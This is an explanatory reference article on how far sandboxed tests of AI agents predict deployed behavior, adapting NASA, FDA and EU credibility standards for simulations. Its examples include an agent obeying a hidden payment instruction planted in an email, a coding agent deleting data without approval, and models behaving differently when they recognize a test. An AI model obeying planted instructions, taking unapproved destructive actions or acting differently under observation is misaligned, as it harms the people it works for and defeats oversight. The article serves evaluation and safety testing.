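# Judging When Sandboxed AI Evaluations Predict Behavior in Deployment

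## Sandboxed evaluations and the engineering practice of judging simulations

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, combined with software that lets it take actions, such as running programs, sending messages, querying databases or operating devices, over many steps toward a goal set by a person. A sandboxed evaluation tests an agent in a contained setting, where evaluators simulate some or all of the tools, data, users and consequences, or cut them off from the real world. Developers use the results to help decide whether to release a system and with what restrictions. But the test setting only partly resembles deployment, which means real use, including use inside the developer's own company. Engineers face the same problem when they rely on computer simulations of implants or spacecraft, and over the past two decades they have developed formal procedures for deciding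 how far to trust a simulation.

### What a sandboxed evaluation contains

A sandboxed evaluation runs an AI model inside a scaffold, the software that makes the model an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions. The tools may be real programs on an isolated machine or stand-ins that return plausible answers. Scripts or other AI models play the users, and the data consists of invented documents, emails and accounts. A grader, which can be a program, an AI model or a person, decides whether each run counts as a success, a failure or a violation.

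Suppose a company wants an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. Evaluators build a mock company with an inbox of invented emails, a ledger, and a payment function that logs each transfer but moves no money. In one email they hide a line telling the agent to pay a different account. They give the agent an ordinary instruction to pay the month's invoices, and it works until it reports that it has finished. The grader then searches the log and counts any payment to the planted account as a violation. The evaluators repeat the run many times, rewording or moving the hidden line, and report how often the agent paid that account.

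*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, describes "mock worlds" made of synthetic websites, business documents and emails, planted with secrets, personal data and malicious instructions. It recommends two separate sandboxes, one to measure whether an agent attempts unsafe actions and the other whether someone can induce it to get around its controls.

The simulated company is only one part of a sandbox, which Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) define in *AI Sandboxes* as the whole experiment around a system. They list eight components, S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R). In the invoice example, U is the agent under test, E is the mock company, and B is the boundary that keeps the agent off the real network. C covers what the experimenters can vary, such as the wording of the hidden line. M stands for the monitors, I for the means of intervening to stop a run, and A for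 the preserved record, including software versions. R is the residual risk, which includes whatever the setup leaves out, such as a supplier who phones to complain or an attacker who tries again after a first failure. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule for comparing systems, and a simulator is only the model of the world. Singh and colleagues hold that neither alone can support a claim about safety in deployment.

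The most obvious reason to test in a sandbox is that mistakes there do little harm. Evaluators can watch an agent delete records or transfer money without real losses, and they can trace which intermediate step led to the violation. They can also stage situations that seldom arise in real use and control the test conditions. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that a fair comparison of AI models needs matched conditions, which live websites and search services do not readily provide. It also acknowledges that a sandbox may omit dynamics present in deployment, and it treats controlled and live tests as complementary.

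Such omissions can hide failures. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed simulated smart-home scenarios on physical devices. All 240 trials with lights had passed in an advanced simulator, but a camera recorded 42 failures on the physical lights. Each lasted less than a second, and a check of the lights' settled state could not detect them. These are false clearances, meaning cases that pass in the sandbox but fail in the real setting. Their importance depends on the light's purpose, since a momentary fault is at most a nuisance in a living-room lamp but could be serious in a warning light.

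### How engineers came to assess simulations formally

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the space shuttle Columbia during launch. *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, by Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues, recounts how engineers estimated the damage with a program named Crater while the crew was in orbit. NASA had developed Crater in the Apollo years to predict the pits that micrometeoroids leave, and had later adapted it to the tiles on the shuttle's underside. The program overestimated damage within its validated limits, but nobody knew how precise it was outside them. The foam was an estimated 400 times larger than the inputs for which NASA had validated Crater. The engineer who ran the analysis had used the program only twice before.

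Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick. The engineers discounted the result because the program had exaggerated damage in tests with small projectiles and did not model the denser lower layer of the tile. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. The investigators found that the mission's managers never got a full account of the analysis's assumptions and uncertainties. Part of the failure was in how the engineers judged Crater's output. The prediction was so far outside the program's tested range that they had no sound basis for believing or dismissing it, but they dismissed it using experience from inside that range.

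In January 2004, a NASA review team called for a standard on models and simulations, and the agency issued the permanent version in July 2008. The standard is meant to show people making critical decisions how credible simulation results are. *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations: Credibility Assessment Scale*, by Babula, Bertch and colleagues, describes the rating method in that first version. Analysts scored eight factors from 0 to 4, including verification, validation, input data quality and staff qualifications, and the lowest score became the overall score. The decision maker received this rating along with the best estimate, its uncertainty and any caveats. The scale "does not purport to measure credibility" and leaves that judgment to the decision maker. The current edition, *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), has 43 requirements for what engineers must do and report,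 but leaves the methods to each discipline.

NASA (2026) explains in its handbook to the standard that the agency relies on models more than most industries do because many of its systems are one of a kind and flight tests are costly and risky. Commercial aviation can make up for a model's weaknesses with hours of test flight. AI developers are in a similar position with everyday errors, which they can observe in use. With the gravest failures they are closer to NASA, because they cannot safely wait for those failures to happen.

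The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) borrowed several of NASA's concepts for V&V 40, its 2018 standard for simulations of medical devices. Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021) explain its logic in *In silico trials*. The analyst starts with the decision to be made, states what part the simulation will play in it, and assesses the model risk, which combines the simulation's influence on the decision with the harm a wrong decision could cause. That risk determines how much evidence the simulation needs. Under this approach, extra detail does not in itself make a simulation better. Viceconti and colleagues point out that a more complex model has more uncertain parameters and can make basic errors harder to find.

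The European Union wrote similar principles into law for self-driving vehicles in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). A manufacturer that offers virtual tests as evidence for approval of an automated driving system must document how it built, checked and validated the simulation. The approval authority reviews the documents and may run its own physical tests. This assessment defines the "envelope" within which the virtual tool can support approval. The March 2026 amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), added requirements for automated parking and left the rules on simulation credibility unchanged.

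The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on V&V 40 in *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation in medical device submissions* (2023), a guidance document of recommendations without binding force. Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist, went through its nine steps in a webinar of the same title:

1. State the question of interest, which must be precise and about the real world. "Is the device safe?" is too broad; whether an implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected load is about right.
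2. State the context of use: what the simulation covers, how its output will help answer the question, and what other evidence will count.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Identify the evidence to collect.
5. Choose the factors that matter for each kind of evidence, and set the rigor required of each. A bench test might need one sample, several, or enough for statistical analysis.
6. Explain why the planned evidence would be adequate if it came out as expected. FDA suggests that manufacturers bring it the plan at this point.
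7. Carry out the plan.
8. Judge whether the evidence obtained supports the intended use, taking in any goals missed.
9. Write a self-contained report on credibility, separate from the simulation results.

The order of the steps matters because the manufacturer argues for adequacy before it has the results, which makes it harder to lower the standard to fit the evidence.

### The basic terms, and the tie to a stated use

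The FDA defines credibility as trust in the predictive capability of a computational model. For a sandbox, credibility is how much the evidence justifies trusting its predictions for one stated use. Most of that evidence comes from two activities.

Verification means checking that the sandbox and its scoring do what their designers specified. In the invoice example, the evaluators would confirm that the payment function logs every transfer and that the grader flags every payment to the planted account. They need no data from a real company to do this. Validation means checking sandbox results against a comparator, which is data from the real setting or the best available substitute, such as records from a supervised pilot in a real accounts department. Viceconti and colleagues state categorically that there is no validation without comparator data. NASA's equivalent term, "referent", can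 include a similar system or a more faithful simulation, but agreement with a substitute is weaker evidence the less the substitute resembles the real system.

A sandbox can therefore pass verification perfectly and still predict nothing about deployment. Software engineers use "verification" and "validation" differently from people who build simulations. As Blattnig and colleagues explain, verification in software means testing a product against its specification, validation means determining whether it suffices for its intended use, and each gives a yes-or-no answer. For simulations, both are matters of degree. An AI developer who reports a "validated" test environment may mean only that it works as software.

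A simulation is credible only for particular uses. NASA defines validation as the degree to which a model accurately represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses", and V&V 40 ties credibility to a specific context of use. Even if Crater was adequate for small debris, that did not justify using it for a large block of foam. A simulation's domain of validation is the range of conditions in which engineers have compared it with a comparator and found agreement. Predictions outside that domain need separate justification.

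Suppose the evaluators of the invoice agent obtain pilot data and find that the sandbox predicts well how often the agent obeys crude hidden instructions in English emails. They can then rely on the sandbox for that question, as long as the agent and its tools stay the same. But they have learned little about whether the agent pays duplicate invoices, or how it fares against an attacker who studies its behavior. Calling the sandbox "realistic" would not answer either question, because the features that make it realistic for one question may be irrelevant to another.

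### What changes when the system under test is an AI agent

When engineers simulate an implant, they replace it with equations, and their main concern is whether the equations describe it accurately. In an AI sandbox, evaluators usually test the actual model that the developer plans to release and simulate its surroundings. They have to confirm that the model version and scaffold match those planned for release, since a difference in either would make the agent itself a stand-in. Once they have, most of the remaining doubt is about whether the invented emails, tool responses and simulated colleagues resemble what the agent will encounter in use.

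Vehicle testing offers the closest precedent. The EU regulation covers hardware-in-the-loop tests, which connect a vehicle subsystem's final hardware, running its final software, to a simulated environment, and vehicle-in-the-loop tests, which place a real vehicle in a partly virtual world. In closed-loop testing, the simulated objects respond to what the system does. Most agent sandboxes are closed-loop too. The agent sends a message, a simulated colleague answers, and the answer shapes the agent's next step, so one implausible reply early in a run can lead to events that would never occur in an office.

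The precedent is imperfect because the physical side of a driving simulation rests on known mechanics, while nobody has equations for how a supplier or a colleague behaves. Evaluators of agents therefore have less basis for extending a result beyond the conditions they have checked. Part of verification also doesn't apply, because a mock inbox has none of the numerical error that engineers estimate when a computer solves equations in small steps. Its typical faults are broken tools and a grader that miscounts.

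An implant bends the same way whether or not the load comes from a test rig, but an AI model may recognize that it is being tested, a capacity known as evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. Evaluators therefore have to consider how the test environment looks to the model as well as how closely it matches deployment.

None of the engineering documents was written for sandboxed AI evaluations. FDA limits its guidance to models built from first principles, such as the laws of physics, and expressly excludes standalone statistical and machine-learning models. NASA's 2026 handbook does apply its standard to AI models that predict how a real system will respond, but it describes the standard as less applicable to uses of AI that make no such prediction, such as generative chatbots. An agent sandbox can fall outside FDA's scope both because the system under test is a machine-learning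 model and because, in some designs, another language model simulates the tools or users. A developer that follows the nine steps for a sandbox therefore cannot claim to have met FDA's recommendations. Evaluators need to justify the method on its merits and find substitutes for the parts that depend on physics.

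## Stating the decision, the context of use and the cost of error

The first three steps of the FDA procedure set out the question of interest, the context of use and the model risk. They apply to AI with little change because they concern the decision and not the physics of the simulation. FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) already applies these steps, taken from V&V 40, to AI models that supply evidence about drugs.

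### From "the agent is safe" to a question that evidence can answer

The claim that an agent is safe can be tested only after someone specifies the agent, who will use it, what it can access, and which outcomes count as unsafe. The question of interest also has to be about the real world. For an invoice agent, it is better to ask how often the agent will pay an attacker's account once the accounts department uses it every day than whether it passed an injection test, which is only a question about the sandbox.

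The context of use describes the sandbox's role in answering that question and the conditions under which it plays that role. NASA requires a similar record, covering the aspects of the real system that the simulation includes, the conditions in which engineers intend to validate it, and the decisions its results will inform. For an AI agent, the record should name the system, users, tools, permissions, period and decision, since a change in any of them can change the answer.

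Naming the system means giving the model version, the scaffold and settings such as how long the model may reason. Published evaluations often omit these details. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, estimated that 52.5% of abstracts made claims about a whole class, such as "LLMs", although the researchers had tested specific models in specific configurations. Only 21.2% of the papers on models with a reasoning mode disclosed whether and how the researchers had used it.

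Users matter because a clerk who reads every proposed payment catches errors that a hurried colleague would approve. Tools and permissions limit the damage, so the same model is far less dangerous if it can draft payments but not send them. The period matters because attackers adapt, software changes, and a constant failure rate produces more failures the longer the agent runs. The decision matters because a company considering another month of supervised use can tolerate more doubt than one about to remove supervision altogether.

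For the invoice agent, the context of use might read as follows. The company will use the sandbox to estimate how often this version pays a planted account when the hidden instruction arrives in an English email. It will combine that estimate with records from a six-week supervised pilot to decide whether the agent may send payments under $1,000 without approval during the next quarter.

The question of interest can be wider than what the sandbox covers. FDA's guidance *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), which adapts V&V 40 to drug development, allows for this and recommends a separate assessment for each question. If the company also worries about fraud by telephone, it needs other evidence, because the mock company in the sandbox receives no phone calls.

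Without such a statement, people can easily misuse accurate data. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes this failure as recurrent in measurements of deployed AI. For example, evaluators looking for weaknesses may fill a sandbox with the hardest attacks they know. The share of runs that fail is then accurate for those attacks, but it does not estimate how often the agent will fail on ordinary mail.

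### Five claims that need different evidence

Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a benchmark score, which many people present as a direct measurement, is an inference about capability that rests on assumptions evaluators often leave unstated. Those assumptions depend on the claim being made. Developers may want to use the same sandbox to show that a behavior can occur, how often it occurs, whether a new model is better or worse than the last, whether a system passes a threshold, or that a capability is absent.

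It is easiest to establish that a behavior can occur, because one genuine run is enough. The evaluators do not need a representative set of tasks, but they do need to read the log closely, because a fault in the simulator can look like a fault in the agent. In *OccuBench* (2026), which tests agents on professional tasks in workplaces simulated by language models, one simulator left a database specialist off a staff roster. The agent failed the task because it assigned the job to the only person listed. A genuine violation shows only that the behavior is possible under the conditions of that run, so the evaluators must also ask whether those conditions could arise in deployment.

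A claim about how often something happens needs many runs on tasks that resemble real work in kind and proportion. It also needs a check against reality, because any distortion in the sandbox affects the measured rate. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports a study by Seshadri and colleagues of agents handling retail customers, in which the agents' success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Compared with real people in four countries, the simulated customers made the agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so a single correction factor could not fix the error. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) states that benchmarks typically support descriptive claims at most, meaning statements about what happened in a particular sample under particular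 conditions. For example, "the agent paid the planted account in 2% of runs" is a descriptive claim, and more evidence is needed to conclude that "it will do so in 2% of cases."

Comparisons between two models can remain valid despite some of these distortions, because an error that makes both look equally bad cancels out. Engineers use imperfect simulations in a similar way. *An Accelerated Thrombosis Model for Computational Fluid Dynamics Simulations* concludes that its simulation of blood pumps can support relative comparisons of where clots may form, although only four experimental data points were available to check it. In *OccuBench*, two of the simulators ranked 24 of 28 pairs of AI models in the same order and agreed on the top three, but both could still differ from a real workplace. The errors also do not cancel if the two models respond differently to the sandbox itself, for instance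 because only the newer one recognizes a test.

A comparison can also mislead by chance. Suppose the old invoice agent pays the planted account in 12 of 1,000 runs and the new one in 6, so the failure rate appears to have halved. If both versions really failed in 0.9% of runs, a gap at least that wide would still appear in about one in five such comparisons.

The closer a result is to a threshold, the more accurate it must be to support a claim that the system passes. *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* proposes comparing the error in a simulation of blood flowing through a narrow channel with the gap between the predicted stress on the blood and the stress that would damage red cells. Similarly, suppose a company will accept violations in 1% of tasks. If the sandbox rate is 0.01%, the real rate could be ten times higher without changing the decision. If the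 sandbox rate is 0.8%, a real rate one third higher would exceed the limit.

The hardest claim to support is that a capability is absent. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts the definition that a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried, and warns that failing a test does not imply that the system lacks the competence. The model may have lacked a suitable tool, misread the instructions or made little effort. Along with the test results, evaluators therefore need evidence of how hard they tried to draw the capability out and whether their tasks covered the different ways of exercising it. An accepted measure to check results against would help, but *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of tests for behavior that could put AI systems beyond human control, found no established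 one.

Lacking a capability is also different from lacking a propensity, which is a tendency to do something unprompted. An agent that never attacks another computer during thousands of ordinary tasks may still be able to do so when asked.

### Model risk and the grid

In V&V 40, the amount of evidence a claim needs depends on model risk, which combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the decision relies on the simulation relative to other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the harm from an incorrect decision could be. "Model" here means the simulation, so in an AI evaluation it refers to the sandbox.

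FDA scientists stress that analysts should judge consequence from the question of interest alone, ignoring the simulation. A good sandbox result therefore cannot lower the rating. FDA recommends considering both how severe the harm could be and how probable it is, but the relevant probability is the chance that a wrong decision leads to harm. The chance that the decision is wrong does not enter into it. Analysts then combine the two ratings, for example on a grid like this one:

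| Decision consequence | Low influence | Medium influence | High influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium risk | Medium to high | High |
| Medium | Low to medium | Medium | Medium to high |
| Low | Low | Low to medium | Medium |

The grid is a convention, and analysts can fill it in differently. Under the M15 guidance, analysts should justify every rating in writing, and when the two ratings differ, the weightier one can determine the risk. A case in the top left corner could therefore be rated high risk.

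NASA weighs the same two considerations in its criticality assessment, which has five levels on each axis. The most useful difference for AI developers is that NASA rates influence by what other evidence exists, which makes it harder for a team to call a sandbox "just one input" without naming the others. Influence is "controlling" when engineers have no data from the real system, none from a similar system and no other simulation. It is "moderate" when, for instance, they have limited tests of the real system and ample data from similar ones, and "negligible" when they have ample data from the real system in its real environment. For an agent, a supervised pilot would count as data from the real system, and logs from the previous model would count as data from a similar one.

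V&V 40 uses model risk to set how rigorous the evidence must be, whereas NASA uses criticality largely to decide whether a simulation must follow its standard. NASA's suggested grid has 25 cells. A simulation in one of the six red cells is a clear candidate for full compliance. In the nine yellow cells, project managers and NASA's technical authority decide whether it should comply, and in the ten green cells there is no critical reason to comply. A simulation that informs a potentially catastrophic decision is never green, even if its influence on the decision is negligible. NASA also asks projects to put numbers on the boundaries between levels of consequence. In one of its examples, a cost above 15% of the program's budget counts as catastrophic.

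### One result, two levels of risk

*Fluid-structure interaction simulation of mechanical aortic valves* explains that influence depends on the context of use but consequence does not. The same simulation can therefore carry more risk in one role than in another. FDA's draft guidance on AI illustrates this with two hypothetical cases, both with a high consequence. In one, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose. The model's influence is high, so the risk is high too. In the other, an AI system checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug, but the manufacturer also independently measures a sample from each batch, so the system's influence is low and the risk is medium.

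Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, quantify the difference. They considered two roles for one simulation of a titanium plate for broken ribs, and rated the consequence as medium in both. The simulation had to match bench tests of the existing design to within 5% if it was the only evidence for a design change, but only to within 10% if it supplemented physical tests of new shapes. Its errors on the existing design ranged from about 2% to 4.7%, within both limits. An error of 7% would have been acceptable only in the supplementary role.

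The same reasoning applies to the invoice agent. Suppose it pays no planted account in 1,000 sandbox runs. If the company also has a long supervised pilot and an outside security test, these would probably expose an error in the sandbox before it did harm. If the company releases the agent on the sandbox result alone, an unrealistic set of emails could lead directly to theft. If the consequence is high, the extra evidence lowers the risk from high to medium on the grid above. To make the risk low, the company would also have to reduce the consequence, for instance by capping each payment at a trivial sum.

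Extra evidence reduces the sandbox's influence on the decision only if it could expose the sandbox's errors. A second sandbox built from the same invented emails would probably fail in the same way. In *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*, ASME's V&V 40 committee notes developers that cannot gather the evidence they need can instead redefine the context of use, and with it the risk and the standard of evidence. For example, the company could let the agent prepare payments but still require a person to approve each one.

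### Fixing the acceptance criteria before seeing the results

Acceptance criteria define what results would be good enough. The developer needs one criterion for the agent, such as the highest tolerable rate of misdirected payments, and another for the sandbox, such as how closely its rates must match those in a pilot. The M15 guidance recommends that drug developers define technical criteria before they access the data or perform the analysis, as appropriate to the use. They may change the plan, but they should document and justify the changes.

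Fixing the criteria early guards against both a lowered standard and bias in the many small choices that affect the result. Evaluators decide, for example, whether to drop runs in which a tool crashed, and whether a payment that the agent reversed a minute later counts as a violation. Either answer may be reasonable, but a team that knows the agent has narrowly failed is likely to look harder for reasons to exclude a violation than for reasons to add one. The reported rate then partly reflects the team's hopes, and a statistical interval around it does not account for this bias, because it covers only chance variation.

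The rib-plate study shows how criteria can conflict. Besides the 5% limit, Park and Lee required the simulation's error to stay within the estimated uncertainty of the comparison, and they called this the final criterion. Two of the five measurements failed it, but Park and Lee judged the simulation acceptable because all five errors were below 5%. Their target required agreement only on key comparisons, so the judgment may be defensible. A rule set in advance for resolving such conflicts would have left less room for doubt.

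Researchers who change their rules after seeing results can limit what they claim. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for rating how well developers have engineered their agents to contain risk, revised its rules in this way, so it presents its findings as information about the rating scheme, not about the quality of the software it rated. A company that revises its criteria after a sandbox test can also apply the new criteria to fresh runs.

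### An invented example: the coding agent

The following example is invented. A software company wants to let a coding agent work on its engineers' projects without a person approving each step. Its main worry is an unapproved destructive action, in which the agent deletes or overwrites code, data or settings without permission. Before the test, the company writes down this plan:

| Item | The company's statement |
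|---|---|
| Question of interest | In what share of real tasks will the agent take at least one unapproved destructive action? |
| System | One fixed version of the model and scaffold |
| Users | The company's own engineers |
| Tools and permissions | The agent can edit files, run programs and change test databases, but cannot reach customers' data or live services |
| Period | The first 12 weeks after release, at an expected 40,000 tasks a week |
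| Decision | Whether to release the agent without step-by-step approval |
| Role of the sandbox | To estimate the rate; it is the only evidence so far |
| Acceptance criterion | At most 0.5% of tasks |

The agent takes an unapproved destructive action in 6 of 3,000 sandbox runs, or 0.2%. The 95% interval, a range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with this count, is about 0.07% to 0.44%. If the agent behaved the same way in deployment, about 80 tasks a week would be affected, with an interval of roughly 30 to 175. The company's limit is 200 a week.

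The company can tolerate such a limit only because it keeps backups and its engineers can usually restore whatever is lost within hours, so it rates the consequence as medium. Irreversible actions would need a separate question and a much lower limit. Influence is high while the sandbox is the only evidence, which makes the model risk medium to high.

Because the company's claim is about a threshold, it matters how far the real rate could exceed the sandbox estimate before passing 0.5%. That limit is 2.5 times the estimate but only about 1.1 times the upper end of the interval. The interval allows only for chance and assumes that the 3,000 runs are independent. It does not cover differences between the sandbox tasks and the ones engineers will assign, destructive actions that the grader missed, or a change in the model's behavior because it recognized a test. The company does not yet know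 how large any of these errors is.

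## Deciding what kind of validation evidence is needed

The company with the coding agent could check its sandbox in several ways. It could ask its engineers whether the tasks look familiar, rerun some tasks on copies of real projects, or count what happens after release. These checks differ in cost and in how much they prove, so the company has to choose which ones it needs for its decision. Three published schemes can help. NASA ranks validation evidence in levels, the FDA sorts it into categories, and researchers at the Technical University of Munich have proposed a ladder for simulators that are AI models.

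### NASA's validation levels

NASA grades validation from 0 to 4 on how closely the comparator resembles the real system, how much of the real system's operating range the comparisons cover, and how many of the simulation's outputs agree with the data.

| Level | Comparator | Operating conditions covered | Outputs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The real system in its operating environment | The full range | All |
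| 3 | The real system in a representative environment | A significant part of the range | All important ones |
| 2 | A representative system | Points within the range | At least some important ones |
| 1 | None yet, but the intended use is clear and the concept of the simulation is sound | None | None |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | None | None |

NASA assigns a simulation a level only if it meets every condition for that level. Suppose a developer compares an invoice sandbox with records of live payments, the most realistic comparison possible. If the records cover only a handful of suppliers who write in English, but the agent will deal with hundreds in six languages, the sandbox rates no higher than Level 2.

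Level 1 has to come first because a simulation can match data for the wrong reasons. For an AI sandbox, Level 1 means listing what could make the agent fail in deployment and checking that the sandbox contains it. If nobody in the mock company gives contradictory instructions, the sandbox cannot show how the agent handles them, even if the agent's overall failure rate in the sandbox matches its rate in deployment.

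At Levels 2 to 4, NASA also accepts comparison with a more detailed simulation, provided that simulation itself meets the conditions for the level claimed. Agreement between two sandboxes is therefore weak validation evidence until someone has checked one of them against real-world behavior.

The top level requires data from the real system in real operation, so it is often unavailable when engineers need it most. NASA notes that Level 3 is the highest level possible before a first mission. A developer about to release a new kind of agent faces the same limit.

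### FDA's categories of credibility evidence

The FDA lists eight categories of evidence about a simulation. Two cover verification, through tests of the code and estimates of numerical error and uncertainty under the conditions of use. Three are forms of validation, which compare the simulation with bench tests, with data from animals or patients, or with statistics on a whole population. The other three are calibration results, known behavior that the simulation reproduces without being designed to, and arguments that its equations and assumptions are plausible.

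FDA says the categories are a communication tool, not a ranking. It recommends that every submission cover software errors, numerical error and the simulation's ability to reproduce real behavior, but it doesn't say which categories a given device needs. Within each category, the manufacturer defines grades of rigor and picks one to suit the model risk. For example, a medium risk could justify a middle grade for the number of samples in a bench test.

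A good reason not to rank the categories is that a well-controlled test on a substitute can be worth more than a few poorly recorded observations of the real thing. For example, metal implants can heat up during an MRI scan, and researchers check their predictions of that heating with a bench test because using clinical data would be very difficult. NASA's levels, by contrast, rise with closeness to the real system.

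The population category is the most relevant to sandboxes with simulated users. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated trial of breast imaging with 2,986 synthetic patients, none of whom corresponds to a real person. Researchers cannot check such patients one by one, but they can compare the group's results with those of real patients. The simulated customers and colleagues in an AI sandbox don't correspond to real people either. But a match at group level can hide errors that cancel out. If simulated shoppers distort success rates on hard and moderately difficult tasks in opposite directions, as in the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the overall rate may still be correct, but it would be wrong for any deployment with a different mix of tasks.

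The FDA also distinguishes calibration from validation. Calibration means adjusting a simulation until it fits known data, while validation requires data that wasn't used to build it. If evaluators change the mix of sandbox tasks until the failure rate matches last quarter's logs, they have calibrated the sandbox and still need other logs to validate it. NASA suggests calibrating on one part of the data and keeping the rest for validation.

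### A ladder for simulators that are AI models

The NASA and FDA schemes were developed around simulations whose equations engineers can inspect. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different kind of simulation, the world model, which is an AI model that has learned from recordings, such as video of human driving, to generate what happens next. Researchers now use world models to test robots and self-driving software. But a world model's predictions are unsupported for actions that people rarely or never took in its recordings.

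The same concern applies when a language model simulates the tools or colleagues in an agent sandbox. Its training data contains many ordinary office exchanges and probably far fewer examples of what happens after an agent overwrites payroll records. Its responses may therefore be least reliable after the unusual actions that evaluators most want to study.

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels, and a simulator must satisfy each before it can claim the next:

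- **L0, generation quality:** the simulated world looks plausible.
- **L1, action-robust:** the world responds to what the system under test does, and different actions lead to correspondingly different events.
- **L2, envelope-declared:** the simulator's reactions hold up against reality within declared conditions and for a declared length of run, and it detects and refuses anything outside them.
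- **L3, failure-attributable:** evaluators can tell whether a failure came from the simulator or from the system under test.
- **L4, verdict-transfer-validated:** within the declared conditions, measured results in the simulator correlate with real ones.

A simulator that reaches only L0 or L1 does not yet produce verdicts that can be used as evidence. NASA's scale has no counterpart to L1, because a physics simulation computes its response from the inputs. L3 matters for agent sandboxes too. When a simulator left a database specialist off a staff roster, anyone who saw only the score would have blamed the agent for the simulator's mistake.

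The top rung is in one respect easier to reach than NASA's Level 4, because it requires only correlation, which is weaker than agreement. Suppose a simulator gives three agents failure rates of 1%, 2% and 3%, and their real rates are 10%, 20% and 30%. The correlation is perfect, but a company that relied on the simulator to enforce a 5% limit on failures would approve all three. Oefinger and colleagues present the ladder as an initial proposal and acknowledge that nobody has tested whether its levels are sufficient or in the right order.

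### Why a realistic appearance is weak evidence

The researchers tried the lower rungs on two driving world models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. They took 400 clips of real driving, 50 for each of eight maneuvers such as curving left or stopping, and had each model generate video of a car following a commanded path. They scored how closely the videos resembled real footage. A separate program estimated from each video which maneuver the car had made and where it had gone.

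| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real footage, standard score (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Distance from real footage, score more sensitive to motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Videos showing the commanded maneuver (chance is 12.5%) | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Videos ending within 3 m of the commanded position | 8% | 28% |
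| Time before the average error exceeded half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produced the better-looking video, but Epona followed commands better on every measure. An evaluator who chose a simulator by appearance would have picked the one in which the car more often deviated from the driving software's commands. Even Epona showed the wrong maneuver in nearly half the videos, so neither model looks ready for use in evaluating driving software.

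Comparing two models can show that the one with better-looking video may be less responsive, but not how often this happens. Vista's lead on the standard visual score was small, and Epona was slightly ahead on a third score, for the realism of the car's path. The two models also differ in design, training data and size, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. The researchers compared each video with the commanded path, not with the measured motion of a real car, so they did not test the core of L2.

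Conversely, a crude simulation can predict well. NASA gives the example of a program that predicts the current from the International Space Station's solar arrays when parts of the station shade them. The program simplifies the station's shape and mostly ignores light reflected from nearby hardware. Its predictions still matched telemetry and video from orbit, and NASA's handbook rates it at Level 4 for validation.

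Appearance is a poor guide because it has little to do with how the simulated world reacts. An accountant can judge the tone and layout of emails in a mock inbox, but the result of a run may depend on whether a rejected payment returns the right error message, or whether a simulated colleague objects when the agent skips a step. Errors also build up. In the driving test, the average gap between the commanded and actual path grew by about half a meter each second in Epona and one meter in Vista. Likewise, an agent sandbox may be adequate for a ten-step task but misleading for a 200-step one, and a reviewer who samples only the start of each run would not notice.

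Some realism is still necessary. An incoherent world makes testing impossible, and a crude one may lead the agent to recognize that it is being tested.

### Five levels of evidence for an AI sandbox

None of the three schemes fits an agent sandbox without changes. The table below is this reference's own synthesis, and no standards body has adopted it. It uses letters to avoid confusion with the numbered scales. The examples are invented and concern the coding agent's unapproved destructive actions.

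| Level | Evidence | Illustrative example | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Experts judge that the sandbox looks realistic | Ten engineers read 50 sandbox tasks and say they resemble their own work | Nobody has compared the agent's behavior with anything |
| B | The agent's behavior responds sensibly to controlled changes | Destructive actions become rarer when the instructions forbid them, and do not change when evaluators rename the folders | The direction can be right and the rate badly wrong |
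| C | Results agree with a richer test | The agent repeats 500 tasks on full copies of real projects, with engineers giving the instructions | Both tests may share a flaw |
| D | Results agree with past deployments | Run on the previous version of the agent, the sandbox reproduces the rate in that version's logs | The new agent may fail in new ways, or evaluators may have tuned the sandbox to the logs |
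| E | A forecast fixed in advance proves correct after release | The company records a predicted rate and a margin of error, releases the agent, and counts | The confirmation comes too late for the release it concerns |

Level A corresponds roughly to L0 on the driving ladder and Level B to L1. Level C resembles NASA's comparison with a representative system or a more detailed simulation, and Level D adds real users and real consequences. Level E requires a forecast recorded before release, which none of the three schemes requires. NASA wants engineers to set the criteria for agreement before they validate a simulation, but it lets them compare the simulation with data that already exist. Recording the forecast before release, as OpenAI has done for some of its models, prevents evaluators from tuning the sandbox to match the deployment results.

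The order of the levels is a default and can change with the case. Level C tests the agent that the company will release, while Level D relies on an older one, so a company learns more from both than from either alone. Coverage also matters, as it does on NASA's scale. A company that reports Level D should say which tasks and outcomes the comparison included, because agreement about deleted files is not evidence of agreement about overwritten files.

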